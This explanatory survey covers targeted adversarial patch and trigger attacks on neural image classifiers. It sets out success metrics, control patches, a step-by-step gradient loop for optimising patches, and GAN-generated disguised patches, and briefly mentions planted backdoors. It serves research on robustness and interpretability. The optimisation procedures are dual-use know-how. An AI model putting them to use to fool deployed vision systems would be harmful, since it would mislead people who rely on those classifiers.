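# Targeted Trigger and Patch Attacks on Neural Classifiers

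## What a targeted attack on a classifier is and how its success is measured

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues showed in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) that the image-recognition network InceptionV1 correctly labels a photograph of a grey whale, but that pasting a small picture of a baseball onto the photograph changes the label to "great white shark".

This is a targeted patch attack. The attacker picks a source class (what the image shows, here a grey whale) and a target class (the wrong answer the attacker wants), then looks for an addition that makes the classifier assign source-class inputs to the target class. Any addition with this effect is a trigger, whether it is an object, a texture, a style or, for models that take text input, a string of words. A patch is a small contiguous region of an image that the attacker may fill with any content.

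People look for triggers to improve security and to diagnose what a network has learned. If a person can put a trigger into words, such as "whale plus baseball gives shark", those words are a claim about the network that can be checked. Much of the research is therefore about whether looking inside a network finds triggers better than simpler methods do.

### From image to label

A classifier takes an input and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. The network first computes a raw score per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into confidences that are positive and add up to 1:

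p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The class with the highest confidence is the label, or top-1 prediction. For example, if a three-class classifier outputs logits of 4 for grey whale, 2 for great white shark and 1 for baseball, the confidences are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the label is grey whale. If a trigger raises only the shark logit, from 2 to 5, the confidences become about 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01. The label changes to great white shark even though the whale logit is still 4.

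Most experiments on patches use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its validation set, which researchers don't use for training, has 50 photographs of each class. Most networks trained on ImageNet are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network applies the same set of units to every overlapping region of the image, and each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. A vision transformer divides the image into squares and computes, at each layer, how much information each square should take from every other square.

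In both designs, the units produce numbers called activations. The vector of activations at one layer serves as the input's embedding. The penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, is especially useful because each logit is normally a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant. Two images with nearly the same penultimate activations therefore get nearly the same logits, even if they look very different to a person.

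### Faint changes, patches and planted triggers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), produced such a change for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) in a single step. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then shifted every value by the same tiny amount in that direction. The problem remains after a decade of defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that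 most convolutional networks are vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

For a targeted attack of this faint kind, the attacker wants the altered image x′ that makes the target class t as likely as possible while no pixel value moves by more than a small ε:

maximise log P(t | x′) subject to max |x′ − x| ≤ ε

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that constraint and put another in its place. Inside one region the attacker may do anything, and outside it nothing. If the mask m equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch, then

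x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The size of the region varies between studies. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows about 5% of the image, and *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) allows a sixteenth. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) pastes squares of 100 by 100 pixels into images of 256 by 256, which is about 15%.

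A patch can change the correct label of an image, whereas a faint change leaves the picture looking the same and so leaves the label the same. If the patch shows a large enough baseball, for example, "baseball" is arguably the correct label. Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore count an attack as successful only if the network's answer differs from the one a human would give. This definition is sensible, but it requires someone to look at the images, or at least to make sure the patch does not show the target.

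To plant a trigger (a trojan or backdoor), an attacker who controls the training data or the weights teaches the model, before it is used, to output the target class whenever a chosen feature appears. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. The baseball is interesting partly because nobody planted it.

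### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's label. In the notation of *Vax-a-Net* (2020), where f(x) is the vector of confidences and r is the change to the input x, the condition is arg max f(x + r) ≠ arg max f(x). For a targeted attack, it is arg max f(x + r) = t, where t is the class the attacker chose. On ImageNet, 999 labels satisfy the first condition and one satisfies the second, so the two success rates are not comparable, though papers report both as "attack success rate". In *Vision Transformers* (2025), for example, success means only that the model fails to output the class "person".

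The gap can be wide. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) gives the two rates separately, and for an earlier white-box patch they are 20.9% for any wrong label and 11.3% for the target, so nearly half of the errors went somewhere the attacker had not chosen. (For the paper's own attack the figures are 99.83% and 99.98%. A target hit on a source image is always also an error, so the second number can exceed the first only if the two counts treat some images differently.)

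Attacks also differ in how many inputs one trigger has to work on. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) orders attacks by the set of images over which the attacker optimises. Optimising over one image gives an attack on that image alone, over all images of one source class a class-universal attack, and over the whole dataset a universal attack. A class-universal trigger works on the chosen class but may also affect others. When Benz and colleagues optimised a faint change only on the source class, it also moved many images of other classes to the target, and they had to add a penalty to limit this. With the penalty, on two of their ImageNet networks, the change moved about 73% of source-class images to the target, and still moved 14% to 17% of the other images.

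Finally, attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. White-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each logit would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Black-box attackers can only use the model's outputs or prepare the attack on other models before trying it on the real one. NIST further divides attacks that use the model's outputs by whether the system returns confidences or only the final label. It also has a "gray-box" category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights.

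### The four parts of a search

Every method for finding a trigger has four parts: a set of candidates, a score to maximise, a search procedure, and a test of whether the result counts. In the attack by Hu and colleagues on models for infrared images, for example, the candidates are all grey-scale squares of about 5% of the image, at any position. The score, which they write as an equivalent loss to minimise, rewards confidence in the target class and similarity between the image's embedding and that of the target's name. It penalises the strongest rival class and the original label. The search tries up to five random positions, with ten gradient steps at each, and stops as soon as one passes the test. If none passes, it runs up to 290 more steps on the most promising position. A result passes if the target class ranks first, with a lead of more than 0.02 over the runner-up, on an image that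 the model had originally labelled correctly.

A gradient search uses a score instead of the test itself because it needs a value that responds to a tiny change in one pixel, and the test gives only a yes or no. Hu and colleagues do not count a good score alone as a success.

Knowledge of a network's internals can help with any of the first three parts, by narrowing the candidates, supplying the score or steering the search. In the baseball example, a person got the idea from looking at pictures of the network's activations. The test needs only the model's outputs, so a trigger computed from the weights and a trigger somebody guessed can be tested in exactly the same way. For the comparison to be fair, both methods should have had similar candidates and a similar number of tries. The test images should also be new, because a patch that came out best of several hundred on one set of photographs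 will usually do a little worse on the next set. For this reason, Benz and colleagues build their attack on training images and report results on validation images.

### Counting successes

The 2022 paper by Casper and colleagues defines the success rate as the share of patched images that the model labels as the target, minus the share that it already labelled as the target without the patch. Suppose a source class has 50 test images. The model labels 3 of them (6%) as the target without the patch and 31 (62%) with it. The success rate is 62% − 6% = 56%.

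The subtraction matters when source and target look alike, because the model then confuses some of the images even without the patch. It also lowers the maximum possible score, to 94% in this example. Hu and colleagues avoid that by keeping only images that the model labels correctly before the patch is added. If this removes the 3 confused images and the model labeled the other 47 correctly, the patch succeeds on 28 of 47, or 60%. The same patch on the same photographs therefore scores 62%, 56% or 60%, depending on how success is defined.

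Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) raise a related objection in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They study patches that stop a model from locating a person, but the same calculation applies to classification. On some images, the model fails when only a plain gray square covers the person's torso. The raw success rate counts those failures as successes for the patch, while subtracting the gray square's failure rate can overcorrect when that rate is high. Liang et al. therefore consider only images on which the model still succeeds under a gray square of the same size, and count how many of those the real patch causes it to fail on.

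Measured success rates also vary by chance. With 50 images, each image changes the rate by two percentage points, and if the images are independent draws, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. A difference of 5 points between two methods on one source class could easily be due to chance. Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 images, which reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points.

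Some papers instead report target confidence averaged over the source images. This average captures partial progress that a count of labels would miss, but it can't be converted into a success rate. A mean of 0.4 over 100 images can come from 40 images at 1.0 and 60 at 0, which gives a success rate of 40% if the clean rate is zero. It can also come from 100 images at 0.4, each with the source class at 0.45, which gives a success rate of 0%. On a single image, a target confidence above 0.5 guarantees the top rank because no other class can have as much, but a lower confidence may also be enough, such as 0.2 among 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues, who plot mean target confidence, therefore describe the share of attacks above 0.5 as a lower bound on top-1 success.

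Attacks look most successful when a patch only has to fool the model on one image. In 2022, Casper and colleagues tested ten natural patches (ordinary photographs) on each of 5,000 pairs of similar classes. For all but one of the pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one source image, but only 6.9% of the 50,000 patches worked on at least half of the source images. When the classes were unrelated, with clothing as the source and traffic objects as the target, 54% of 1,000 patches fooled the network on at least one image, and only one patch worked on at least half. The number of attempts explains much of the difference between the two measures. Ten patches tested on 50 images make 500 attempts, and if each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time.

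### Three controls

A high success rate does not show why a patch works. To find out, researchers test control patches that share some property with the attack patch but lack its other properties.

A patch of random noise serves as a control for occlusion. Any patch covers part of the image, and if it hides the whale's head, the model may fall back on its second choice. When the target is that second choice, as it often is for similar classes, hiding the source looks the same as a successful targeted attack. Carter and colleagues ran a noise patch alongside each of their attacks for this reason, and the physical tests in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) use both a black screen and a screen of noise. It is wise to use more than one control, because their effects can differ. In an experiment in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)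 Final Report* (2026), black and noise patches had no effect in the background of a scene, but both had some effect in the foreground, where black was more effective than noise. The optimised patch was more effective than either in every position.

A random natural image tests whether any foreign object would change the label. Noise cannot test this because it lacks the edges, colours and recognisable object of a real photograph. The TrojAI experiment used a similar control, a sign from outside the model's list of classes, which also did worse than the optimised patch. For a method that searches a library of photographs, the natural control is a set of random picks from the same library, put through the same selection. If the method reports the best 10 of 300 images, the control should also report its best 10 of 300.

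The third control is a crop from a picture of the target class. It tests whether the attack merely shows the model an example of the target. This is a concern even for optimised patches. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), patches that made a classifier label a chimpanzee as a ladybug or an orange often looked like the target. For universal patches, however, the control usually performs poorly. Brown and colleagues found that a photograph of a real toaster was far less effective than their toaster patch, and in 2021 experiments by Casper and colleagues, pictures of the target class produced a mean target confidence of only 0.0024.

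In the 2022 experiments, 10.4% of the control patches, which were crops from target-class images, worked on at least half of the source images, compared with 6.9% of the patches found by the search. Crops did much better than a year earlier because the patches were larger, the classes were similar instead of random, and the crops had gone through the same screening as the attack. The search was also more difficult because Casper and colleagues had discarded every candidate for which the network ranked the target among its ten most likely labels. Still, the 6.9% rate is not evidence that the search finds unusually strong patches, since crops from target photographs had a higher success rate.

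## Optimising a patch pixel by pixel

An attacker who has a network's weights can start from a patch of random pixels and use gradients to improve it step by step. In 2017, Brown and colleagues used this method to make a patch that causes classifiers to output "toaster". They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed copy of the patch to the table and took another photograph, VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

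### How the search works

Brown and colleagues write A(p, x, l, t) for the image that results when someone transforms patch p by t (a rotation and a change of size) and pastes it at location l on image x. It is the same masking operation as before, except that the mask now depends on l and t:

A(p, x, l, t) = (1 − m)·x + m·t(p)

The search looks for the patch that maximises

E[ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

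where E stands for the average over training images, random locations and random transformations. The idea of averaging over transformations comes from Athalye and colleagues, who used it to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles. A patch optimised for one photograph and one position can depend on details of both. If the average covers thousands of combinations, such a patch scores badly, and only a patch that works almost anywhere scores well.

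Because the objective averages the logarithm of the target's probability, raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 on one image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0.1 to 1 on another. Small increases in probability on images where the patch still fails can therefore raise the average a lot.

The search itself is a short loop:

1. Fill the patch with random values.
2. Take a batch of training images and paste the patch onto each one at a random location, angle and size.
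3. Run the network and compute the average log-probability of the target.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to every pixel value in the patch.
5. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the average, and clip any value that leaves the range a pixel can take.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the average no longer rises.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The procedure uses them only through the gradient in step 4, and it doesn't require knowing what any unit in the network responds to. In terms of the four parts of a search, the network's internals guide the procedure but do not narrow the set of candidates, which includes every possible patch.

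The training images determine whether the loop produces a universal or a class-universal patch. If they all show grey whales, the patch is class-universal and can use anything those photographs share, such as open water. The best class-universal patch scores at least as well on average over these images as the best universal patch, because the universal patch is also a candidate. Since the average excludes photographs of other classes, the patch may change their labels too.

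Brown and colleagues tested patches in a range of sizes. They trained one patch on a single network, one on five networks at once, and one on four networks for use against a fifth. Larger patches succeeded more often. A patch that must produce a chosen label on any image, at any position and on a network it wasn't trained on needs far more area than an attack tailored to one image. For comparison, they cite an attack that changes a single pixel of a 32-by-32 image, about 0.1% of the pixels, and causes any wrong label on most images.

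Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested the method with a patch of 84 by 84 pixels, 14% of the image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, all of which the network had labelled correctly. With "toaster" as the target, the success rate was 99.1% on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 100% on VGG16.

Some later attacks use a different score. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tests its defence against one of them, LaVAN (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), which raises the target's logit and lowers the source's at the same time. The difference between these two logits, called the margin, also helps explain why a small patch can have such a large effect.

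### Why a small patch can outweigh the object

Many convolutional networks end in the same way. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of cells, each with its own vector of activations f_i. The network averages these vectors over all N cells, and a linear layer turns the average into logits, with a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c for each class c. The margin between target t and source s is then

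z_t − z_s = (w_t − w_s)·(1/N) Σ f_i + (b_t − b_s)

Averaging and then applying a linear layer gives the same result as applying the layer to each cell and then averaging, as Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, point out. The margin is therefore a plain mean over the cells:

z_t − z_s = (1/N) Σ m_i, where m_i = (w_t − w_s)·f_i + (b_t − b_s)

Suppose the grid has 7 × 7 = 49 cells, as in ResNet-50 with images of 224 × 224 pixels. Every cell favours the source class by 2, so each m_i = −2. A patch fills 4 cells and gives each a margin g in favour of the target. The margins of the other 45 cells add up to −90. For the target to overtake the source, 4g must exceed 90, so g must be more than 22.5.

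In general, if each of the N − k uncovered cells favours the source by a, the patch needs more than a(N − k)/k in each of its k cells. With 8 cells instead of 4, the requirement falls from 22.5 to 10.25, and with 1 cell it rises to 96.

A value of 22.5 is more than ten times what any cell of the original image contributes, but averaging does not limit the effect of outliers. If each cell instead counted as one vote for its highest-scoring class, the patch would lose by 45 to 4, however extreme its content. The activations in most of these networks also have no upper limit, so a search can push them far beyond the values photographs produce.

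Measurements support this account. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels, the network misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet images, and they found extremely large values for the wrong class in individual cells. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found that universal patches usually produce deep feature vectors with very large norms. A very large value of (w_t − w_s)·f_i requires a large norm for f_i, since the value can't exceed the norm of w_t − w_s times the norm of f_i.

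The example's most important simplification is that the patch affects only the cells it fills. In ResNet-50, each cell of the last grid depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the image, although the centre of the region counts for much more than its edges. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a patch with the area of about one and a half cells raised the share of cells whose own top class was wrong from 59.9% to 84.4%, equivalent to 12 extra cells out of 49. If a patch in the example could shift 12 cells equally, it would need to shift each by only a little over 6.

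Real images also don't spread the source margin evenly. Suppose the same total of 98 comes from 10 cells that show the whale, at 9.8 each, and the background contributes nothing. A patch over 4 background cells then needs more than 24.5 per cell. A patch over 4 whale cells needs more than 14.7, because it also removes part of the source margin. The patch must also raise the target's score above those of the other 998 classes. The formula does not apply to every network. VGG16, for instance, gives each position in its last grid its own weights instead of averaging the grid.

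The formula suggests why similar classes are easier to swap. A photograph of a grey whale contains much of what the network uses to recognise a great white shark, such as water and a large grey body, so its cells favour the whale class over the shark class by a smaller margin. If that margin is 0.5 per cell instead of 2, the patch in the example needs to favour the target by only 5.6 per cell.

This argument is incomplete, though. If the two classes have nearly the same weight vector, w_t − w_s is short, which shrinks both the source class's lead and the amount by which a patch can reduce it. Similarity helps the attack only if the lead shrinks more than the patch's effect does. This is plausible for a patch that shows exactly the features that separate the two classes, such as a shark's teeth. The copy/paste experiments of Casper and colleagues fit the argument, since natural patches were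 far more likely to work on most source images when the classes were similar.

### Moving one class and sparing the rest

An attacker may want only one class to change, so that a system seems to work normally otherwise. Benz and colleagues designed their double-targeted perturbations for this. A perturbation δ here is a faint change to the whole image, the same for every image, and the attacker minimises a loss with two terms:

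L = L_move + α·L_keep

The first term uses images of the source class s, where z stands for the logits after the change:

L_move = max(z_s − max_{i≠s} z_i, 0) + max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −D)

Its first part is positive as long as the source class ranks first, and zero afterwards. The second part keeps falling until the target leads every other class by D. The second term uses images of all other classes and is the usual cross-entropy loss, with y as the label the network gave before the change:

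L_keep = −log P(y | x + δ)

At each step, half of the batch comes from the source class and half from the other classes. Because of the two limits in L_move, moving a source image further brings no gain once it has reached the target class with a lead of D. The search can then focus on lowering L_keep.

Without L_keep, on ImageNet, δ moved nearly all source images to the target, but also 74.5% of the images from other classes. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Benz and colleagues measured its effect on ResNet-50:

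| Weight α | Source images moved to the target | Other images moved to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 94% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 90% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% |

The main results use α = 1. At that setting, about 16% of ImageNet images from the other classes also moved to the target class. Because there are 999 other classes, this is about 8,000 images in the full validation set, compared with about 37 from the source class. The count excludes images that moved to a third class. The attack was much more selective on German traffic signs. For one pair of signs, it moved all source images and fewer than 2% of the others, perhaps because photographs of the same sign differ so little.

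The ten ImageNet pairs also complicate the argument about similar classes. On two of the networks, the attack changed photocopier to castle on 94% and 86% of the images, but changed fireboat to aircraft carrier, a more similar pair, on only 72% and 70%. Ten randomly chosen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but similarity between the classes may matter little when a search can adjust every pixel.

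Benz and colleagues then confined the change to a circle and removed the limit on its strength, which turned it into a patch. The patch made VGG16 classify 80% of hammer images as "hummingbird", and the success rates for two other class pairs were 92% and 96%. But it also changed the predicted class of 42% to 45% of images from other classes, even though the loss penalised this.

The cell formula may explain this. A patch that affects only its own cells adds the same amount to the target's logit whatever the rest of the image shows. If that amount is enough to get hammers classified as the target, it is also enough for any other image that is no harder to move to the target class. To be more selective, a patch has to interact with what surrounds it, and a faint change spread over the whole image has more opportunity to do that.

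### Ten patches on 127 networks

Most papers test a patch on the networks it was made for. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023) instead tested the same ten patches on 127 networks. Each patch has its own target, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar", and measures 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. They trained each patch on three networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), using only 20 images with random shifts and rotations. They then pasted every patch onto the same 5,000 test images.

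On the three training networks, the target ranked first on 26%, 43% and 61% of the images. Pintor and colleagues report twelve other networks in detail, and the highest rate among them was 10.6%, for Inception v3. For three networks that their developers had trained to resist faint adversarial changes, the rate was 0.5% or lower. (These figures do not subtract the images already labelled as the target, but with 1,000 classes that makes little difference.)

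The patches still reduced accuracy on unfamiliar networks. GoogLeNet's accuracy, for example, fell from 69.7% to 46.9%, although it predicted the target on only 9% of the images. The target was among its ten most likely labels on 48% of the images, so the patch had often raised the target's logit, but not by enough. The three resistant networks also lost 13 to 16 percentage points of accuracy, but almost never predicted the target. The patches therefore transfer fairly well if any error counts as a success, but mostly fail to transfer as targeted attacks.

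Even on the training networks, these rates are far below the 99% to 100% that Dutta and Zhang measured. Patch size probably explains part of the difference. In the cell example, a patch covering 5% of the grid needs a margin of about 38 per cell, and one covering 14% needs about 12. The smaller patches also had to work on three networks at once and were trained on few images.

### Results on vision transformers

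Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. In the original design, an extra vector called the class token collects information from all squares of the image, and the network computes a weight for each square instead of taking a plain average over cells. In a simplified picture with a single such step, the margin is a weighted mean, and a patch can raise its own weight as well as its own margin. If the patch attracts half of the weight and the rest of the image favours the source by 2, a patch margin just above 2 is enough to outweigh it. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue that this is how patches mislead transformers.

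Their measurements, made to evaluate a defence, show how little area a patch needs. Without the defence, the transformer ViT-B/16 labels 80.5% of ImageNet images correctly. A patch made with Brown and colleagues' method reduces this to 3.6% at 40 by 40 pixels, 2.9% at 45 by 45 and 1.2% at 50 by 50, sizes that cover about 3% to 5% of the image. DINOv2, a newer transformer, falls from 83.8% to between 5.0% and 7.5%. These figures count all lost accuracy, so the share of images given the target label could be lower than the drop. The paper's tables also contain errors: one accuracy is 100.3%, and several rows for two different attacks are identical. Some errors of this kind would not change the finding that accuracy collapses, but they could account for the differences between patch sizes.

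Dutta and Zhang measured how often a patch made the classifier predict the target class. With the patch covering 14% of the image and "toaster" as the target, Brown and colleagues' method succeeded on 99.8% of images against the transformer Swin-Tiny and 97.9% against the larger Swin-Base, about the same as against the convolutional networks. Dutta and Zhang's own attack optimises a separate patch for each image and keeps it close to the original colours, so that people hardly notice it. Against Swin-Base, it succeeded on 72.2% of images when the patch covered 2% of the image, and on at least 90.7% when it covered 4% or more.

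Dutta and Zhang also tested Brown and colleagues' explanation of why their patch works. According to that explanation, a photograph may show several objects but has only one label, so a network has to learn which object is the most salient, and a patch can be more salient than any real object. Dutta and Zhang used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image matter most for a label. For about 70% of their own nearly invisible patches, the most important point lay outside the patch, so salience is not necessary for a targeted attack. It may still explain Brown and colleagues' patches, which contained the most important point in the examples Dutta and Zhang show.

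A transformer's earlier training may also affect how well it resists patches. *Vision Transformers* compares four person classifiers that share a design (ViT-B/16) but had different earlier training. The patches made a network first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, miss the person in 40% of the images, the lowest rate of the four. The highest rate was 99.97%, for DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. The study suggests that more varied training data makes a network more resistant. But it used one patch per network and a single random seed, and the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, so they could also hide much of the person.

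A patch that works on every image is harder to find than one made for a single image. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) reports this for models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA-1.5. The most sensitive regions lie in different places in different images, and a fixed set of patches can't cover them all.

### What a patch says about the network

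A patch optimised pixel by pixel is usually impossible to describe. This doesn't matter to an attacker, who only needs the patch to work, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know what the network has learned wrongly. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Brown and colleagues' patch "does not look like a real object". Brown and colleagues expected that people who noticed one might take it for art. They also made a version that looks like a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign and keeps much of the original's effect, but the tie-dye pattern has nothing to do with why the network outputs "toaster".

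Some optimised patches resemble a recognisable object, but that object is often the target, as with the ladybug and orange patches mentioned earlier. A patch that looks like an orange shows roughly what the network associates with oranges, but not which ordinary objects the network would mistake for one.

Anyone can test the baseball on the whale again with other baseballs and whales, but the only way to test a pixel patch is to paste the same pixels again. The cell formula gives a reason to expect this, since the search rewards any content that produces a large enough margin, and most possible content looks like nothing a camera would record. Knowing the weights makes the search very effective, but the result is several thousand pixel values with no explanation. One response is to keep using gradients but restrict the search, for example to pictures that an image generator can produce.

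## Making patches with an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real photographs from generated pictures. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, most latent vectors produce a picture that looks like a photograph, and a small change to the vector changes the picture in a coherent way, for example by making the petals of a flower wider.

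An attacker can place a generator G in front of the classifier and search over the latent vector z, so that the patch is p = G(z). The chain rule converts the gradient for the pixels into a gradient for z:

∂L/∂z = (∂G/∂z)ᵀ · ∂L/∂p

A colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while a latent vector often has 128. Each latent value changes many pixels at once, so the search can't reach most of the speckled patterns that a pixel search tends to find. Of the four parts of a search, the generator narrows the candidates. It adds information about photographs, but information about the classifier still comes only from the gradient.

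### How the feature-level attack works

In 2021, Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator that can produce pictures of all the ImageNet classes, to build an attack of this kind. They changed the values in one of its internal layers and found that slight changes to its input also helped. An internal layer holds far more numbers than the latent vector, which gives the search more freedom but also lets the output drift further from what BigGAN would normally produce.

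They tried three ways of getting the result into an image. In a patch attack, the generator makes a square picture, which the attacker pastes over a sixteenth of a photograph. A region attack starts from a picture that BigGAN generates. The attacker replaces one square block of the internal layer with learned values and lets the rest of the generator finish the picture, so the new feature blends into its surroundings. To make a generalised patch, the attacker compares the pictures before and after a region attack, smooths the differences and cuts out the 10% of pixels that changed most. This patch can have any shape and go onto any image. Patch attacks were generally the most successful.

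The search looks for the change δ to the generator's layer that minimises

E[ −log P(target | A(x, δ, t, l)) ] + L_reg

The first part is Brown and colleagues' objective with the sign reversed, averaged over source images x, transformations t and locations l. For patches, the transformations include blur, noise, colour shifts, rotation and changes of perspective. L_reg always contains a total-variation term, TV, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises fine-grained patterns. It can also contain three "disguise" terms:

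L_reg = λ₁·TV + λ₂·L_real + λ₃·H − λ₄·L_target

L_real is low when BigGAN's discriminator takes the patch for a real picture.

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c) is the entropy of a classifier's confidences when it is given only the patch. It is 0 if one class gets all the confidence and about 6.9 if 1,000 classes share it equally, so a low value means that the patch clearly looks like one class, and the search determines which one.

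L_target equals −log P(target | patch alone). L_target is subtracted in the total, so the total falls when the classifier assigns the target class a low probability given the patch alone.

Casper and colleagues assessed the disguise with networks trained to resist faint adversarial changes. This made the patches easier for people to interpret. An ordinary classifier would work poorly here because the search could fool it into labeling an object that isn't there.

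The disguise terms apply to a patch that fills the frame, but the attack uses the patch at a sixteenth of that area, and a search can exploit the difference. One patch with the target "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane at full size but also had a pufferfish's patterning and colours. Casper and colleagues suggest that the finer, crane-like details may fade when the patch shrinks, leaving the pufferfish-like ones more prominent. If so, the patch passes the disguise test but still works partly by looking like the target.

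### Seven versions of the attack

To find out what each part contributes, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions:

- the full method
- four versions that each lacked one part (the generator or one of the three disguise terms)
- a version with the generator and no disguise terms
- a version with neither, which is Brown and colleagues' pixel search

All seven versions started from a BigGAN-generated image and kept the total-variation penalty and the transformations. For each version, the team made universal patches for random target classes until 250 passed a disguise test, meaning that the attacked ResNet-50 did not label the patch alone as the target. They then measured each patch's mean target confidence over 100 source images.

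Of the seven versions, the pixel search had the lowest target confidence and the third-lowest pass rate. The generator-only version differs from it only in using the generator, so the generator made the attack more effective among patches that passed the test. Some disguise terms improved the disguise but weakened the attack, and an attacker can adjust that balance through the weights λ.

The team estimated how realistic a patch would look to a person by measuring how confident another network, Inception-v3, was in the class it assigned to the patch. The full method and the version without the discriminator did best, so the discriminator added little by this measure, while the generator, the entropy term and the target term each helped. But the measure favours the entropy term, which optimises almost the same quantity on a different network. The team felt that the full method gave the best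 disguises.

Selecting 250 passing patches affects this comparison. If half of a method's patches pass, getting 250 takes about 500 attempts, and the confidence figures leave out the rejected half. Pixel searches often produce a picture of the target, and those patches may be the strongest, but the test removes them. This may be one reason why Brown and colleagues' method came last here, although it succeeded on over 99% of images in Dutta and Zhang's ResNet-50 test. The patch in that test was also more than twice as large, had a single target ("toaster") and faced no penalty on fine patterns. The ablation shows that a generator helps an attacker who needs a disguised patch, but it doesn't show whether a generator helps other attackers.

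The earlier control used whole photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, which reached a mean target confidence of only 0.0024. Crops from the centres of such photographs reached 0.0018. An even split over 1,000 classes would give 0.001. Both control figures are averages over random pictures, whereas every optimised patch comes from a search.

### Printed patches and a held-out network

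For a physical test, Casper and colleagues made 100 new patches with the full method and printed the ten with the highest mean target confidence. They photographed each one next to nine objects, including a backpack, a lemon and a toaster, all of which the network labelled correctly without a patch. The mean target confidence over the 90 photographs was 0.312, a drop of less than half from its digital value.

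The standard deviation was 0.318, so the results varied widely. Together, the two numbers mean that anywhere from about 9% to 54% of the photographs could have had a target confidence above 0.5. The test also covered only the best tenth of the patches. Its 90 photographs share ten patches and nine objects, so they are less informative than 90 independent trials.

The team also tested whether patches transfer to a network not used in the search. They optimised patches against AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, a vision transformer and two ResNet-50 networks trained to resist faint changes, then tried them on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many failed, but a "sizable fraction" reached a mean target confidence above 0.1. The published examples are the five best of 64. A mean of 0.1 is a hundred times what an even split across the classes would give, but patches that reach it may change few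 labels. The held-out network was also somewhat familiar, since two of the networks used for optimisation had the same architecture.

### Flowers and redrawn photographs

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, wanted patches that would not arouse suspicion. They chose flowers, which can plausibly appear on a T-shirt or a sticker, and trained a small GAN on 945 flower pictures from Google Images. Their search runs as follows:

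1. Draw a random latent vector of 128 values and generate a flower.
2. Cut away the background and paste the flower into the lower-right corner of a batch of images.
3. Change every latent value by 0.01 in the direction that makes the target more likely and the source class less likely, and repeat for 20 steps.
4. If the flower fools enough of the batch, test it on further images. Otherwise, start again with a new random flower.

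Each latent value can move by at most 0.2 in 20 steps, while the random starting values have a standard deviation of 1. Each run therefore searches only images close to its starting flower, and much of the method's success probably comes from the restarts.

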